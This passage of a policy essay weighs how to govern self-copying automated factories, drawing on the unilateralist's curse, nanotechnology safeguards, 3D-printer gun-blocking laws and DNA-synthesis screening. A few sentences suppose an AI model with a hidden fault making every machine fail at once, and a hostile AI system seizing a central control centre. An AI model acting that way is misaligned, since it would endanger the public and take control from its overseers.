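The 1% is invented, since nobody has data on this. But the formula also shows how reliable owners would have to be. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each owner's chance would have to be about 0.02% with 500 owners, and roughly one in ten million with a million owners.

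The formula assumes owners act independently, which often isn't true. Suppose each of the 500 owners has a 0.1% chance of dangerous use in a calm year and a 1.9% chance in a crisis year, and half of all years are crisis years. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one dangerous use in a given year falls to about 70%. The expected number stays at five a year, so more years pass without any dangerous use, but the other years are worse on average. In the extreme case, all the machines run on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of a hidden fault. The chance of an accident from that fault is then only 1%, but all 500 machines could go wrong together.

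### When well-meaning owners disagree

Well-meaning owners can also cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some step alone, such as publishing the design of a powerful machine. If each member acts on personal judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because one overly optimistic member is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) relates this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

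Suppose that publishing a design would do more harm than good, and that each of five firms has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any firm can publish alone, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If three of the five must agree, the chance falls to 6%. But a vote helps only if the firms make their mistakes separately. If all five trust the same faulty safety test, they will all vote the same way.

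Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists ways to follow it, including a group decision procedure, discussion before anyone acts, and a norm of deferring to the rest of the group. Its examples of the problem include the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

The principle can also do harm, because a group can be wrong to hold back. If the design were beneficial, each firm had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting, and any firm could veto publication, at least one would block it 67% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical blog post, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity.

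Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse is not a general flaw of collective action, because agents who know they are fallible can allow for their own mistakes. A firm that sees four equally well-informed competitors hold back should suspect that it has missed something. This is a fair correction to the theory, but in practice the owner of a new machine may not know how many others have considered the same step, or why they decided against it. A norm of deferring to others would not stop an owner who wants to do harm, so engineers have also looked for safeguards in the machines themselves.

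### Safeguards that engineers have proposed

Most proposals come from the debate about molecular manufacturing, where runaway replication was the main fear. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler suggested that researchers could work with assemblers inside small sealed laboratories. They would send in instructions and get back data, but no material could leave, and the laboratory would destroy its contents if anyone broke in. The scheme works only if nobody builds assemblers outside such a laboratory, and it suits tiny machines much better than a network of mines and steel mills.

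Drexler also proposed "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys bacteria. Defenders would need to build the shields before an attacker was ready, and the shields would have to distinguish dangerous machines from harmless ones. A shield that covered the whole world would give its operator enormous power.

According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the computer scientist Bill Joy argued against developing the technology at all, and Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium. A moratorium would work only if every country able to develop the technology complied. Britain's bans on exporting machinery failed to stop designs from spreading, even though those designs were much easier to keep in the country than designs for self-replicating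 equipment would be.

The Foresight Institute chose self-regulation, citing as an example the rules that American biologists adopted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Its guidelines, which grew out of a workshop and were in draft by 2000, included the principle that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A later version was a set of scorecards on which developers could assess themselves. By the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), the guidelines discussed the need for companies, campaign groups and governments to help enforce controls. This change was sensible, because developers who ignored the guidelines would presumably not assess themselves honestly.

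Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would build the restriction into the machine. The construction machines would have no stored plans and almost no computing power. A separate computer would send each instruction, such as to move an arm one nanometre to the left, and every machine in range would carry it out. The machines could copy themselves when instructed, but would stop if the signal stopped. Freitas and Merkle compare the scheme to a cell, in which ribosomes build whatever protein the messenger molecules specify.

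Freitas and Merkle call this design "inherently safe" because no single machine can work alone, particularly if the computer is large and under direct human control. The design gives strong protection against a machine that escapes, but none against misuse by whoever controls the computer or by somebody who builds a second transmitter. Similarly, the company running the Autofac's AI could refuse a dangerous job, at least until an owner found another AI model that could do it.

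A weaker restriction would let owners run their machines but limit what the machines could make. Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed in 2003 that a trusted organisation develop and widely distribute a nanofactory with built-in limits that allow only approved products. Users could still invent things by combining standard blocks already known to be safe. Phoenix and Treder hoped that few people would want an unrestricted machine if this one was cheap and useful.

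The plan depends on the limits being extremely hard to remove. Removing a restriction from a printer affects only that printer, but an unrestricted self-copying machine could make unrestricted copies of itself. Licensing, which Dyson imagined for his desert machines, would require inspectors to know where the machines are.

Withholding parts does not require inspectors to find every machine, because owners who need parts must go to the supplier. For now, this would work best with the most advanced chips, but stockpiles, competing suppliers and equipment that can make more of its own parts would all weaken it.

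### Guns from 3D printers

Lawmakers have begun to face a version of this problem with desktop 3D printers, which can make gun parts as well as harmless goods. U.S. police reported recovering nearly 27,500 privately made guns in crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, according to PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. Many of these guns come from kits, and the federal figures do not show how many came from printers. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

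Seventeen states now regulate or ban 3D-printed firearms, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Kiowa County Press's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that six states tightened their rules on printed guns or guns without serial numbers in 2026. States can punish the person who makes the gun, restrict the design files or regulate the printer. Regulating printers has drawn interest because people can easily copy, change and pass on the files, according to 3D Printing Industry.

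New York became the first state to place controls on printed gun parts in the 3D printer itself when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in May 2026. Experts will set standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and rejects designs that are too similar. The requirement to install the software cannot begin before 2029, and it will begin later if the experts find that the technology is not yet feasible (Fortune, 2026).

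California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, is even less certain to have any effect. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. ASTM International, a private standards body, has to publish a standard for gun-blocking technology. The state's Department of Justice must start checking for one by July 2027, but can stop looking if none has appeared by July 2029.
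2. The department has to decide whether the standard shows that blocking is technically feasible.
3. If it is, the department has up to 24 months to publish guidance or regulations.
4. A year later, manufacturers may sell printers in California only if they include the technology.

If the standard appeared just before the deadline and the department used all its time, the restriction would start around mid-2032. If no standard appeared, the restriction might never start.

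The bill was originally much stricter. The first version would have banned the sale of any printer not on a state list of approved models, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The version the Assembly passed in May also made it a crime for owners to disable the blocking software. Legislators later removed many of the requirements, including the compulsory declarations by manufacturers, but they also removed an exemption for industrial printers.

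Even if the restriction takes effect, it will cover only new sales and transfers. People who already own printers can keep using them unchanged, according to TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*. California's definition of a 3D printer is also limited to machines that build objects in layers from resin or similar material, which would leave out the mill and lathe in an Autofac. A rule about sales would also miss most machines that could copy themselves, because their owners would make new ones instead of buying them.

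Detection is also difficult, because many ordinary tubes, brackets and levers look like gun parts. As an invented example, suppose one print job in 100,000 is for a gun, and the software catches every gun but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless jobs. Out of a million jobs, it would block ten guns and about 10,000 harmless objects. Owners would soon want a way round the software, and people who set out to evade it could probably find one.

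Supporters have a reasonable case for acting early. *Leading the Way*, by the campaign group Moms Demand Action, argues that printers are getting cheaper and better, so more people who cannot legally buy a gun will be able to make one. Even an imperfect filter might stop some impulsive or unskilled people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that printing guns is rare, impractical and already illegal. Its *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) also warns of risks to privacy, free speech and consumer rights.

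There is no evidence on whether compulsory blocking works, because neither state requires it yet. California's governor cites a 37% fall since 2021 in the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The printer law came too late to explain this fall. Earlier laws may have helped, including a 2022 federal rule that treated many gun kits as firearms, but the trend alone doesn't prove it. State borders also do little to keep guns out. According to the same announcement, 42% of the guns that police recovered and traced in California in 2025 came from dealers in other states.

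### Screening in DNA synthesizers

Biologists used to order most of their synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA itself. The synthesizer is a closer parallel to self-replicating equipment than a 3D printer that makes guns, because a virus made from its DNA could multiply without the machine.

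For years, screening of DNA orders in the United States was mainly voluntary. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* why this is unstable. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. His company and others have therefore asked Congress to regulate them.

In 2024 the US government told agencies to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers and machine makers that followed a screening framework. Makers of benchtop machines were supposed to keep track of a machine if it changed hands. Guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) explains that they also had to make sure that chemicals only they sold, for use only in their machines, went to legitimate customers. This applied even to customers who had bought their machines before the framework existed.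 Control through withheld inputs can therefore reach old machines that a rule about new sales would miss.

A stricter policy replaced the framework on 5 November 2026 and should be fully in force by October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screeners by trying to get past them.

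A university that violates the policy can lose federal funds immediately and be ineligible for them for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money do not have to comply. A future president could also change the policy without Congress's approval.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, gives the reactions of three American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only newly made machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to.

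Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to privately funded customers. The June 2026 version of a California bill would have barred manufacturers from making or selling benchtop machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026). Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt national US rules to keep access to the US market, even without a treaty.

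DNA machines seem easier to control than 3D printers. Many of their buyers depend on public money, some machines need chemicals that only the manufacturer sells, and biologists have lists of known dangerous sequences. But AI may make these lists less useful. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence to do the same harm without resembling anything on a list.

As with printers, there is no good measure of how many attacks screening has prevented. Attacks with synthetic DNA are so rare that a year without one would prove little. NIST's tests could at least measure how often a screener misses a dangerous order. A regulator of automated factories could do the same by submitting disguised designs for dangerous products and counting how many the factories accepted.

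### Who should hold the controls

Requiring approval for every job makes a machine safer only if the approver is suitable. The approver also learns what each owner is making and can stop the work. This could reveal a company's new products to a competitor or let a government shut down its critics' factories. The supplier of a chip that the machines need would also have power over both safety and prices.

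If owners can replace a 3D printer's firmware, the software that runs inside it, manufacturers can't use it to lock them into their products. But regulators also can't rely on that firmware to block the printing of guns. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports that EFF objected to California's proposed ban on disabling the blocking software partly because it would in effect have criminalised independent open-source firmware. A law could perhaps allow independent firmware that passed a test, though hobbyists would find testing expensive.

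The argument for central control rests mainly on the number of owners who could make a mistake. A single operator can check every job against the same list, correct a design fault in every machine and stop them all in an emergency. Hundreds of independent owners would each have to do this properly. If 500 owners each had a 1% chance of making a mistake that could kill millions of people, at least one of them would almost certainly make it.

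But a central operator could also abuse its position. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of this is 5%, compared with a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 owners does something dangerous. Most of the owners' misuses might still be local, like a printed gun, while the operator's might create a permanent dictatorship. A hostile AI system or a foreign army would also need to capture only one control centre instead of 500 factories. So central control looks best against a danger that any owner could cause and nobody could contain, and much worse against the abuse of power.

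*All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by someone who works on AI safety, argues for dispersing power, though it is about AI rather than factories. The writer accepts that the risks are real, but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away people's freedom. For example, there were Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, but the writer still thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it. The writer also does not expect central control to be temporary, because revolutions that concentrate power often end in authoritarian rule.

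Dispersed power is safe only if people can defend themselves against one another. Suppose defenders stop 99 of every 100 dangerous uses. If 500 owners each have a 1% chance of a dangerous use in a year, the chance that at least one gets through falls from over 99% to about 5%. With a million such owners, about 100 would still get through each year, so defence would have to limit the damage as well as prevent attacks. Gronvall makes a similar point about DNA when she calls for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics. Widely owned factories could make protective equipment quickly and would be hard to disable in a single attack. But some weapons are much cheaper to make than to stop, and more factories would not necessarily change that.

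Shared control is meant to keep the power to refuse dangerous jobs without giving it all to one owner or government. Suppose five organisations each hold a key to the AI that runs the factories, and any three can change its rules. If each has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%, again assuming independence. Five agencies of the same government could all become corrupt after one election, so the keys would have to go to bodies that answer to different people, probably in different countries.

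Regulators could also stop companies that profit from selling equipment from deciding who may buy it. A chip supplier might have to sell at a published price to anyone with a safety certificate, while an independent body issued the certificates and a court heard appeals. The DNA policy already separates some of these roles, since suppliers sell the machines, screeners authorise the jobs and NIST tests the screeners. California has taken a similar approach to AI. Two laws that Newsom signed in 2026 set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a public register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

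Audits are vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over their regulator's decisions. Hopkins warns of this in DNA screening. Large suppliers might support expensive rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. Auditors also need a way to enforce their findings, such as cutting off public money, parts or access to AI. The owner of a fully self-sufficient factory might need none of these, so governments that want shared control would have to agree on it while owners still depend on outside suppliers.
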